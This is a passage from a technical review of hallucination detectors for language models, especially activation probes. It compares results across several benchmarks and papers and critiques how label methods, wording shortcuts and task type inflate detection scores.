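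The probe was trained on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses. On 2,700 test responses, its AUROC was 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B as the observer, 0.884 with Qwen2.5 7B, 0.888 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B. Observer size made little difference, perhaps because the source is in the observer's input, so the observer needs less knowledge of its own.

The overall scores somewhat overstate how well the probes detect hallucinations. The six models that wrote the responses hallucinated at very different rates, so a probe can score higher by recognising which kind of model wrote a text. The table shows results separately for each of these models, with the 14B observer.

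| Model that wrote the response | Responses with a hallucination | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 38.0% | 0.865 |

These six scores average 0.857, compared with 0.894 for all the responses together. The two GPT models have the lowest scores, but these are also the least certain, since only 42 of GPT-4's 450 responses contained a hallucination.

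The six models that wrote the test responses also wrote responses in the training data. To test how the probe handles an unfamiliar model, the study retrained the probe, leaving out one model's responses each time. In one version, it also kept the test prompts out of training, because RAGTruth gives every model the same prompts. AUROC fell by only 0.003 on average, and the study estimates that the drop is likely no more than about 0.02. The six models all date from 2023, so responses from newer models might differ more.

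Changing the dataset had a larger effect. Without further training, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering from HaluEval, another hallucination dataset, but 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. RAGTruth has no dialogues, which may explain the lower dialogue scores. It does have summaries, so training on a task does not guarantee good results on the same task in another dataset.

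The study also trained probes on short question-answering examples without source documents, 428,619 for the Qwen observers and 100,000 for Llama. These probes scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth. They also differed from the RAGTruth probes in other ways, such as using compressed versions of the observers and skipping the reduction to 512 numbers. They still scored 0.08 to 0.21 lower than RAGTruth probes that also skipped this reduction. This resembles the result of Obeso and colleagues, where a large supply of short answers also did not replace labelled examples of the right kind.

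Probes trained on the observers' activations outperformed the observers' own answers. When prompted to judge whether a response contained anything unsupported, the same four observers scored between 0.42 and 0.73. The study used the same prompt for every model, so better prompts might narrow the gap. Still, the result suggests that a trained probe can do more than reproduce the answer a model would give if prompted.

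*Grounding Probes* does not compare probes on its observer models with probes on the models that wrote the responses, so it cannot show how much accuracy a detector loses by using a different model's activations. It also provides little evidence about detecting invented facts in general, because the observer can compare the response with the source.

### Finding where a hallucination starts

*External Observers May See More Clearly* makes the missing comparison between observers and writers. Two of its three test sets build on PsiloQA, a dataset that Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) generated automatically in *When Models Lie, We Learn*. GPT-4o wrote questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. Then 24 models answered the questions without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o marked the words in each answer that conflicted with the passage or the reference answer.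 Removing refusals and unsuitable questions left 63,792 training examples and 2,897 test examples.

The GPT-4o labelling cost an estimated $535. To check the labels, three people marked hallucinated spans in 100 English answers. Rykov and colleagues measured agreement by intersection over union, which divides the number of characters both sides marked by the number at least one side marked. Agreement was 71% between GPT-4o and the combined human labels, and averaged 77% between pairs of people. Most answers have a single hallucinated span, usually of fewer than five words, so PsiloQA has finer labels than TriviaQA but does not test long essays.

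The best detector overall in Rykov and colleagues' tests was mmBERT, a small language model that reads the passage, question and answer and marks the unsupported words. They did not test activation probes. They also tested mmBERT on the ChatGPT biographies in HalluEntity, using average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. It scored 56% after training on English PsiloQA, 41% after training on question-answering data from RAGTruth, and 63% after training on both. Training on question answering can help with long biographies, at least for a detector that reads the text. PsiloQA's advantage over RAGTruth may come from its size, since it has about 23,000 English examples and the RAGTruth set has about 5,000.

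*External Observers* tries to find the first token of each hallucination. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is nearly the same as average precision. Random guessing would get a PR-AUC equal to the share of tokens that begin a hallucination, which is very low.

On PsiloQA questions answered by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, detectors using SmolLM2's own activations reached a PR-AUC of 0.362, compared with 0.024 for guessing. Detectors using the activations of Gemma 2 2B as it read the same answers reached 0.471. A different detector, which uses attention patterns, also improved from 0.371 to 0.407 when it switched from SmolLM2 to Gemma.

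Gemma is the more capable model, so it may simply encode more knowledge. The study therefore reversed the sizes by running Mistral-7B's answers to RAGTruth questions through the smaller SmolLM2. The table compares detectors using Mistral's own activations with detectors using SmolLM2's.

| Classifier on top of the activations | Mistral's activations | SmolLM2's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, one token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
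| Network that reads the tokens in both directions | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| The same, with rules for valid label sequences | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same, with rules and an attention layer | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT, with rules for valid label sequences | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The best result with SmolLM2 is slightly higher than the best with Mistral, 0.242 against 0.221. But Mistral's own activations work better with the simplest classifier, which is the closest to an ordinary probe. SmolLM2 does better only with classifiers that use the whole answer, including words after the token being classified, so they couldn't flag a token as soon as the model produces it.

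The gap is also too small to rely on. The test answers contain only 57 tokens that begin a hallucination, and the study trained each classifier once. In a separate check on SmolLM2's answers, replacing the selected layers with random ones raised the simplest classifier's PR-AUC from 0.330 to 0.380, a larger change than the 0.021 between the two best results above. The experiment shows that a smaller observer can nearly match a model's own activations on this dataset, but not that it does better.

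## How do probes compare with other detectors on the same responses?

Researchers who develop a probe usually test it against a few alternatives, on datasets and models they chose themselves. The OpenHalDet benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in June 2026, runs 16 detectors on the same responses. The best probes outperform the other detectors on most kinds of task, but each was trained on labelled examples from the same dataset it was tested on.

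### One set of responses for every detector

Eight of the 17 datasets are question answering, including multiple-choice science, trivia and questions about a supplied passage. The others cover retrieval-augmented generation, summaries, mathematics (two datasets), science problems, code (two), tool use and multilingual reading comprehension. Li and colleagues run all 17 on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and seven of them on Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o-mini gives each response a single label.

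For each prompt, the software saves the model's response, the probabilities of its tokens, its activations, and five more responses sampled at random. The detectors then work from this cache:

- Text-only detectors ask the model how confident it is, or check whether the sampled responses agree with the main one (SelfCheckGPT and lexical similarity).
- Probability-based detectors include perplexity, semantic entropy, two other measures of uncertainty across the samples (LN-Entropy and SAR), and self-evaluation, which asks the model to grade its own answer.
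- Five activation-based detectors learn from labelled responses. SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM are small neural networks, "SEP" is a logistic regression, and ICR Probe uses changes in the activations from layer to layer.
- Three more activation-based detectors come from papers on detection without labels. EigenScore measures how much activations vary across the sampled responses. CCS looks for a direction that gives opposite verdicts on two contrasting versions of an input. HaloScope looks for hallucinations among unlabelled responses.

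The shared cache makes the comparison fairer because a hard set of questions, an odd prompt or an unlucky sample affects every detector that uses the cache. If SAPLMA ranks the responses better than perplexity does, the reason can't be that SAPLMA was tested on an easier model.

The detectors do not always match the original methods. Activation-based detectors average activations over the answer's tokens by default, but there are several exceptions, including the probe called SEP, which reads two token positions. According to the implementation notes, SEP is trained on labels of correct and hallucinated responses, but a table in the same paper lists semantic entropy as its training signal. If the notes are right, SEP is an accuracy probe, and its scores do not measure how well the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues perform.

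### Results by scenario

The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B. The columns for text-only and probability-based detectors show the best method's score in each scenario, which slightly overstates their performance because nobody would know the best method in advance.

| Scenario | Best text-only | Best probability-based | SAPLMA | MIND | "SEP" | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
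| Retrieval-augmented generation | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Science problems | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Tool use | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

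Probes have their clearest advantage on tool use, where the model must choose a tool from a list and write the call. SAPLMA scores 0.93 there with Llama-3.1-8B, and on all four main models it beats the best detector that doesn't use activations by 0.08 to 0.15. But on multilingual reading, all four of these probes do worse than comparing the sampled texts.

Summaries are hard for every detector. SAPLMA reaches only 0.67, and no method exceeds 0.70 on any of the four models. Labeling errors may partly explain the low scores, because GPT-4o-mini judges a one-sentence summary against a reference sentence, and a good summary can pick out a different point.

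Results also depend on the model. The SEP probe scores 0.81 on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B but 0.65 with Qwen3-8B. SAPLMA scores 0.81 on the same Qwen3-8B responses, so that model's activations must contain more information than SEP's score reflects.

Some of the differences between detectors are too small to trust because some of the test sets are small. With Llama-3.2-3B, there are 1,964 test responses for TriviaQA but only 154 for TruthfulQA, 140 for one of the mathematics sets and 33 for HumanEval, a set of coding problems. SAPLMA's score on HumanEval is 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.94.

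The HotpotQA test for Qwen3-8B also seems to be tiny. Every score on it is a multiple of 1/128, as would happen if there were only 64 pairs of a hallucinated and a correct response to compare (a tie counts as half), and therefore at most 65 responses. SAPLMA scores 0.95 on this test and MIND scores 0.58. Leaving out HotpotQA shrinks SAPLMA's lead over MIND on question answering with Qwen3-8B from 0.055 to 0.009.

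Li and colleagues also choose the direction of each detector's score using the test set, so no AUROC falls below 0.5. This helps weak detectors most, especially on small test sets. The HumanEval scores imply a test set with 10 responses in one class and 23 in the other, where random scores would average an AUROC of about 0.59.

### What the family averages hide

On Llama-3.2-3B, the average AUROC is 0.661 for text-only detectors, 0.665 for probability-based ones and 0.659 for activation-based ones. By these averages, access to activations appears to give no advantage. The next table lists each model's averages alongside results for individual detectors.

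| Model | Text-only average | Probability-based average | Activation-based average | Best detector without activations | SAPLMA | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.693 (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.745 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.732 (perplexity) | 0.784 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.606 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.718 (self-evaluation) | 0.757 | 0.742 |
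| Qwen3-14B | 0.618 | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.706 (self-evaluation) | 0.733 | 0.757 |

The activation-based average mixes very different methods. On Llama-3.2-3B, the five detectors trained on labelled responses average 0.688, even with the weak ICR Probe (0.587) included, while the three from the work on unlabelled detection average 0.610. A family's average depends on how many weak methods it includes, but a user would pick one good detector. The best trained probe beats the best detector without activations by 0.04 to 0.06 on each of the four models. The partial results for the 70B model are similar, with MIND averaging 0.796 and self-evaluation 0.740 over its seven datasets.

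Some of the weaker scores also look wrong. Nine of HaloScope's 17 scores are the same for the two smaller Llama models to two decimal places (as percentages), although the models wrote different responses. With Qwen3-8B, LN-Entropy has the same score as perplexity on 13 datasets. This may be because the software substitutes an equivalent of perplexity for LN-Entropy when the sampled responses have no stored probabilities.

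### Seventeen datasets but no transfer test

Li and colleagues split each dataset separately, using 60% of the responses for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. SAPLMA's scores on tool use and trivia therefore come from two different classifiers, each trained on responses from the dataset it was tested on. Neither the main results nor the appendices include a detector trained on one dataset and tested on another.

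Unlike probes, perplexity and self-evaluation need no training on labelled answers. On a new task, a probe's average lead of 0.04 to 0.06 over them could easily disappear, as it did in most of Orgad and colleagues' transfer tests.

Probes also need enough labelled examples. To measure the resources each detector uses, Li and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-3B on at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, which leaves about 60 for training. SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.583, compared with 0.773 for perplexity. In the full benchmark, SAPLMA did better than perplexity on the same four datasets, with 0.725 against 0.673. Perplexity needs no training, so its change of 0.10 shows how noisy the small test was. SAPLMA's change was larger, at 0.14, and its score was lower in the small test, as one would expect with less training data.

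The probe SAPLMA took under 5 seconds per 100 examples, as did perplexity, while most detectors that needed five extra responses took over 430 seconds.

### Larger gaps in other comparisons

Some papers report much larger leads for probes. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, the best probe beats the best sampling-based detector by at least 0.367 on all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On questions from HaluEval, every probe scores at least 0.997, while the sampling-based methods are near chance. By comparison, no detector in OpenHalDet exceeds 0.88 on HaluEval questions.

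The difference may come from who wrote the answers that the detectors judge. HaluEval supplies a correct and a hallucinated answer to each question. A probe can use any difference between the two texts, but sampling-based methods give both the same score, as semantic entropy does on TruthfulQA's supplied answers. Li and colleagues have the models write new answers instead.

OpenHalDet also leaves out an important type of detector, a separate model trained to check whether a source supports a claim. *Grounding Probes* tests one, MiniCheck, on RAGTruth, where it has an AUROC of 0.663, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for the probes on the same responses. However, the probes had been trained on other RAGTruth responses. MiniCheck also has only 770 million parameters, so a larger checker might do better.

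### What activations add to a strong output-based detector

A probe with an AUROC of 0.94 may be of little use to someone who already has a detector that scores 0.99. Li, Ma and Wang (October 2026), a different group from the one behind OpenHalDet, therefore measure how much activations improve a detector that already uses everything else. Their study, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, uses Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks.

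In the open-ended task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalogue identifier. A response counts as wrong only if it contains an identifier that does not exist, so a real identifier for the wrong technique counts as correct. The other task is multiple choice.

The output-based detector combines five kinds of information:

- the identifier or option letter that the model gave
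- surface features such as length and format
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities and agreement among sampled answers
- the prompt

Li, Ma and Wang train a logistic regression on each kind of information, then another one to combine the five scores. They then add a sixth score, from a linear probe on activations, and compute

gain = AUROC(outputs and activations) − AUROC(outputs alone)

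| Task and model | Outputs alone | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Identifiers, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Multiple choice, Llama, with full response text | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

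The main gains are about 0.004 for identifiers and 0.039 for multiple choice. For Qwen, the gain on identifiers also reaches 0.004 when the probe reads a separate statement that each identifier exists.

Activations alone detect errors much better on identifiers than on multiple choice, but they add far less to the output-based detector on identifiers because it already catches most of the same errors. A classifier that uses only the identifier reaches an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. A model may invent the same identifier repeatedly, and an identifier can appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier can memorize which ones are fake.

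The gain on identifiers is small partly because there is little room for improvement. Qwen's output-based detector ranks only 1.1% of the pairs wrongly, so even a perfect detector could add at most 0.011. Relative to the number of wrongly ranked pairs, the gains on identifiers and multiple choice are much closer. Adding activations reduces that number by about 14% on identifiers for both models and by 16% to 17% on multiple choice (using the full response text for Llama).

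The gain from adding activations also depends on how strong the original detector is. When Li, Ma and Wang removed token probabilities and agreement among samples, Qwen's gain on multiple choice rose to 0.257, but only because the output-based detector had fallen to 0.568, and the combined detector got worse. Similarly, in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, activations raise the AUROC by 0.153 when the baseline uses only token probabilities. When the baseline also includes features of the question, the gain is 0.053, with an interval that includes zero (−0.006 to 0.109).

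A probe could still be worth using on multiple choice, even if it adds little to an output-based detector that is already running. For both models, activations alone do slightly better there than all the output information together. A probe also takes little compute, whereas the output-based detector needs several sampled answers to each question.

The study covers only one subject and two mid-sized models, both compressed to 8-bit precision. It measures agreement among samples but does not use semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT, either of which might reduce the gains further. Li, Ma and Wang also could not test the detectors on unseen identifiers, because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of the responses into a single group that could not be split without overlap.

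### Do more complex probes help?

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compare a plain logistic regression with twelve more complicated designs. They use three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets: TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The models process supplied examples of correct and hallucinated responses.

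The logistic regression has an average AUROC of 0.952 at the best layer. Eleven of the twelve alternatives score between 0.680 and 0.890, including a probe that joins the activations of several layers and a network that treats the layers as steps in time. The twelfth aligns the activations of two datasets, so it has no same-dataset score. Lee and colleagues built most of these designs to test particular ideas about the signal, so beating them doesn't show that the logistic regression would beat the best published detectors. On the same data, though, it also beats SAPLMA (0.919) and CLAP, a published probe that uses attention across layers (0.928).

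The logistic regression does well partly because its training discourages large weights. In the usual notation, it minimises

Σ_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + (1/2C) Σ_j w_j²

where BCE is binary cross-entropy and the second term penalises the squared weights. Lee and colleagues use C = 0.001, which multiplies the sum of the squared weights by 500. An activation has around 4,000 numbers, so a probe without this penalty can fit chance patterns in the training examples. Removing the penalty lowers the average AUROC from 0.952 to 0.928. A neural network with comparable care taken over its training scores within 0.002 of the logistic regression on every combination of model and dataset, so SAPLMA's lower score doesn't seem to come from being non-linear.

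The title refers to the difference between the average activations of hallucinated and correct responses. A probe that uses only this direction scores 0.834. When Lee and colleagues remove the direction, detection falls to 0.499, and they conclude that it dominates the signal. However, that fall is almost inevitable for logistic regression, because removing the direction gives both groups the same average activation, and the best weights on the training data are then all zero. The result would look the same if the signal were spread over many directions that added up to this one.

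Choosing the best layer after seeing the results could have inflated the 0.952 score, but probably not by much. A version that chooses five layers using only the training data and averages their predictions scores 0.954, and always using the middle layer gives 0.941. The last layer, which SAPLMA reads by default in OpenHalDet, gives 0.918. Lee and colleagues also tested the logistic regression on 25 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Scores generally rose with model size, but they did not repeat the comparison with the twelve designs.

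The study provides limited evidence about a model's own mistakes because it used supplied pairs, and paired data may also contain shortcuts in the wording. In a small trial on 817 responses that Qwen2.5-7B wrote to TruthfulQA questions, the direction found from supplied pairs had an AUROC of 0.477. Lee and colleagues did not train the competing probes on text the model had written, so simple probes could still be best on such text.

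On the models' own responses in OpenHalDet, SEP, a logistic regression, has a lower overall average than SAPLMA on all four main models, by 0.006 on Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.04 to 0.13 on the others. But the two read different tokens, and the implementation notes don't mention an unusually strong penalty on SEP's weights. In tests by Lee and colleagues, strengthening that penalty raised a comparable last-layer probe's score from 0.889 to 0.921. Running their more strongly penalized probe on the OpenHalDet responses would show whether the extra complexity of SAPLMA and MIND is worthwhile.

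## Can labels and wording inflate a probe's score?

Few researchers can afford to have people check thousands of responses, so most benchmarks either label responses automatically or supply texts that are already labeled. Either method can raise a detector's score without making it better at finding hallucinations.

### Labels based on word overlap

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of labelling the same answers. The first uses ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision P is that sequence's share of the answer's words, recall R is its share of the reference's words, and the score is 2PR/(P + R). An answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. In the second, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the answer agrees with the reference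 in meaning.

Word overlap can mislabel both correct and wrong answers. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1. It scores about 0.29, so a correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "10 December 1815", the wrong answer "12 December 1815" scores 0.67 and counts as correct.

With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words counts as wrong. A detector that measures only length can therefore look good. Suppose a model gets 60 such questions right and 40 wrong, and half of each group are full sentences. For a detector that gives only yes-or-no verdicts,

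AUROC = (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2

A detector that flags every answer written as a full sentence has an AUROC of 0.5 against the true labels, because it flags half the wrong answers and half the right ones. ROUGE labels only the 30 short correct answers as correct and the other 70 as hallucinations. Against the ROUGE labels, the same detector flags 50 of the 70 hallucinations and none of the 30 correct answers, so its AUROC rises to 0.86.

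Janiak and colleagues had three annotators judge 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open questions, and compared their judgments with the labels from ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini. Both methods caught 96% of the hallucinations. But the annotators judged only 40% of the answers that ROUGE labelled as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. (One passage in the paper describes ROUGE's errors the other way round, contradicting the paper's table.) The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers.

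The main experiment used 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. The table gives each detector's average AUROC over the three datasets under the two kinds of label. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet all measure how spread out a model's activations are. None of the six detectors learns from labelled answers.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE | Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini | Mistral-7B, ROUGE | Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini |
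|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| LN-Entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

The largest drop on a single dataset was for perplexity, whose score fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. But three of the six detectors scored slightly higher on Llama's answers under GPT-4o-mini's labels.

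The choice of labels also changes which detector scores highest. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, eRank came first with 0.925 under ROUGE labels. Under GPT-4o-mini's labels, eRank scored 0.678 and semantic entropy came first with 0.729. Simple scores based on the mean and standard deviation of answer length often matched or beat semantic entropy.

Putting five example answers in the prompt made the two kinds of label agree better, probably because the models' answers then looked more like the references. Averaged over the datasets, eRank's drop on Llama shrank from 17% to 4%. Perplexity's drop on Mistral was still 20%.

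A trained probe could be more vulnerable than these detectors, because it learns whatever separates the two labels. If long answers are usually labelled wrong, the probe can learn to recognise long answers. Kossen and colleagues used word overlap to label short answers, whose lengths vary less, so the problem is probably smaller there. A probe can also learn the mistakes of a language model judge, as the audit of Claude's entity labels suggested.

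### Wording that gives the answer away

When researchers supply the answers, wording can inflate a probe's score even if every label is correct. If the correct answers come from one source and the false ones from another, the probe can separate them by style.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to measure this in *PARALLAX* by running 22 detectors on six datasets, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B. Four of the datasets supply a correct and a hallucinated answer to each question: HaluEval, TruthfulQA, the medical set MedHallu and a set of questions about legal cases. *PARALLAX* describes the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as freely generated text with labels added afterwards.

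Their control, TXTEMB, uses no activations. It turns each text into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight (TF-IDF), then measures the cosine between two lists:

score = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

TXTEMB has an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a detector's result as a likely artefact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of TXTEMB's on the same dataset. They chose 0.05 because their 95% confidence intervals typically extended only about 0.024 either side of a score. For any result above 0.85, they also calculate a confidence interval and shuffle the labels 30 times to check that the detector then scores about 0.5.

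Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, averages the activations over a response at four layers, takes the differences between each pair of layers, and applies logistic regression. It scores 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 when the model answers the same kind of question freely. They attribute most of the 0.96 to the supplied text. The score probably fell both because the probe lost the cues in the supplied wording and because the model's own mistakes were more plausible than the supplied ones, and so harder to detect.

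The control is also flawed because its formula requires the reference answer, which a detector in use would not have. The formula gives one number for each pair of answers, so it cannot rank the correct answer against the hallucinated one, and the paper does not explain how that number becomes an AUROC. If the software compares each answer with the reference, a correct answer copied from the reference gets a perfect score whether or not its style distinguishes it from the hallucinated one. A classifier trained only on the words of the answers would be a fairer control.

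The 0.05 rule compares only scores, so it can't establish what evidence a detector uses. A detector that scores the same as the control may be catching different errors, and one that scores far higher could still be using a stylistic difference that word counts miss. The table shows that a shortcut can exist without a probe using it.

| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
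|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TXTEMB | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

On the legal questions, TXTEMB scores 0.89, while DRIFT and SAPLMA score near chance. SAPLMA's 0.54 on HaluEval is harder to explain, because the probes in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* were almost perfect on HaluEval questions. Some of the low scores may come from how Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran the detectors, though they conclude that most established detectors fail.

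### Contradictions in PARALLAX

The first version of *PARALLAX*, dated 16 May 2026, contradicts itself on several results. It says all methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its main table lists 0.39 for PRISM and 0.78 for activation variance, which measures how much activations vary across ten sampled responses. An appendix repeats both figures, so they are probably not typos in the table. The paper also describes RAGTruth as unsolved, which would be wrong if the 0.78 is correct.

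The paper also reports two different scores for TXTEMB, the text control, on HaluBench: about 0.50 and 0.77. The higher score is probably correct, because DRIFT scores 0.915 and a separate check puts it 0.144 above the control, which implies a control score of 0.771. If so, HaluBench also contains a wording shortcut. The paper's strongest positive result is that SAPLMA and DRIFT average 0.88 on HaluBench across twelve models, but a lead of roughly 0.1 over a text control is much less impressive than a lead of 0.38 over guessing.

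Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not apply the 0.05 rule consistently either. In their main table, they leave DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval unflagged and list it as the best result free of artefacts, although it is within 0.02 of the control. They do flag a version of DRIFT that scores 0.95. Another table gives DRIFT's scores as 0.91 on HaluEval and 0.89 on MedHallu, instead of 0.96 and 0.55. The fall to 0.62 still suggests that supplied answers can greatly inflate a score, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

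### Task type in RAGTruth

RAGTruth doesn't use paired answers as HaluEval does, but hallucinations are much more common in one of its three tasks than in the other two. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) showed that this difference can account for most of a detector's score.

In one task, the model describes businesses using Yelp data, which the prompts contain in JSON, a structured text format. Llama-2-7B's 450 test responses include 150 from each of the three tasks. Annotators labeled 123 of the business descriptions as containing a hallucination, compared with 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the news summaries.

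Dubanowska and colleagues built a "naïve classifier" that flags every business description and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 correct ones (12%). Its AUROC is therefore (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) / 2, or 0.712, even though it doesn't use the text of the response. On the same model's responses, SAPLMA scores 0.704 and a semantic entropy probe 0.714. ReDeEP, which measures how much the model relies on the source and how much on its own stored knowledge, scores 0.733 or 0.746 depending on the version.

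A probe could easily learn this rule. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise the JSON task from Llama-2-7B's last-layer activations, and it had an AUROC of 1.0.

The rule scores better on overall AUROC because this metric compares every hallucinated response with every correct one. Llama-2-7B has 226 × 224 = 50,624 such pairs, and 73% of them combine responses from different tasks. Scoring each task separately removes these pairs.

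| Detector and model | Business descriptions | Question answering | Summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, Llama-2-7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA, Llama-2-7B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression, Llama-2-7B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression, Llama-3-8B | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| SAPLMA, Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

SAPLMA's 0.75 on Llama-2-7B and the 0.704 above come from separate runs. Most of the scores fall to between 0.5 and 0.7 when the task is held constant. SAPLMA still reaches 0.89 on Mistral's answers to questions, so some probes detect hallucinations within a single task. Logistic regression does at least as well as ReDeEP on most of these tasks, although Dubanowska and colleagues report the score from its best layer, which may inflate its results.

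The same rule can be used to check the RAGTruth results in *Grounding Probes*. The table compares the rule with the largest observer's probe for each model.

| Model that wrote the responses | Flagging every business description | Probe on Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.776 | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.762 | 0.824 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.886 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.712 | 0.842 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.809 | 0.916 |
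| Llama-2-70B | 0.759 | 0.865 |

The probe beats the rule for every model, by 0.04 to 0.16, so task type cannot explain its whole score. For the two GPT models, however, recognising the task could account for most of the probe's apparent skill at detecting hallucinations.

Task type is one shortcut that comes from the prompt rather than the response. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that many published scores reflect both such shortcuts and a model's awareness of its own knowledge, and that the shortcuts do not carry over to other domains. The yes-or-no questions in BioASQ gave semantic entropy probes a similar advantage.

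### How close to random is the transfer?

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another. They conclude that every method performs close to random outside its training data. On Llama-2-7B, logistic regression scored between 0.45 and 0.56 across the six pairings of different training and test tasks, and SAPLMA scored between 0.46 and 0.65. When they trained on all of RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, logistic regression scored 0.51, ReDeEP 0.52 and SAPLMA 0.55. Logistic regression trained on SQuAD itself scored 0.69.

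Some of these figures probably understate how well the detectors rank responses. The AUROCs for logistic regression almost always equal its recall averaged over the two classes, which is what happens when software calculates AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the probe's probabilities. A probe trained on business descriptions, where 82% of the test responses contain a hallucination, may flag nearly everything in a task where 34% do. Its AUROC calculated from verdicts would then be close to 0.5, even if it gave the hallucinated responses higher probabilities.

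The table above contains a likely example. Logistic regression scores exactly 0.5000 on Llama-3-8B's business descriptions, with the same precision and recall as a detector that flags every response.

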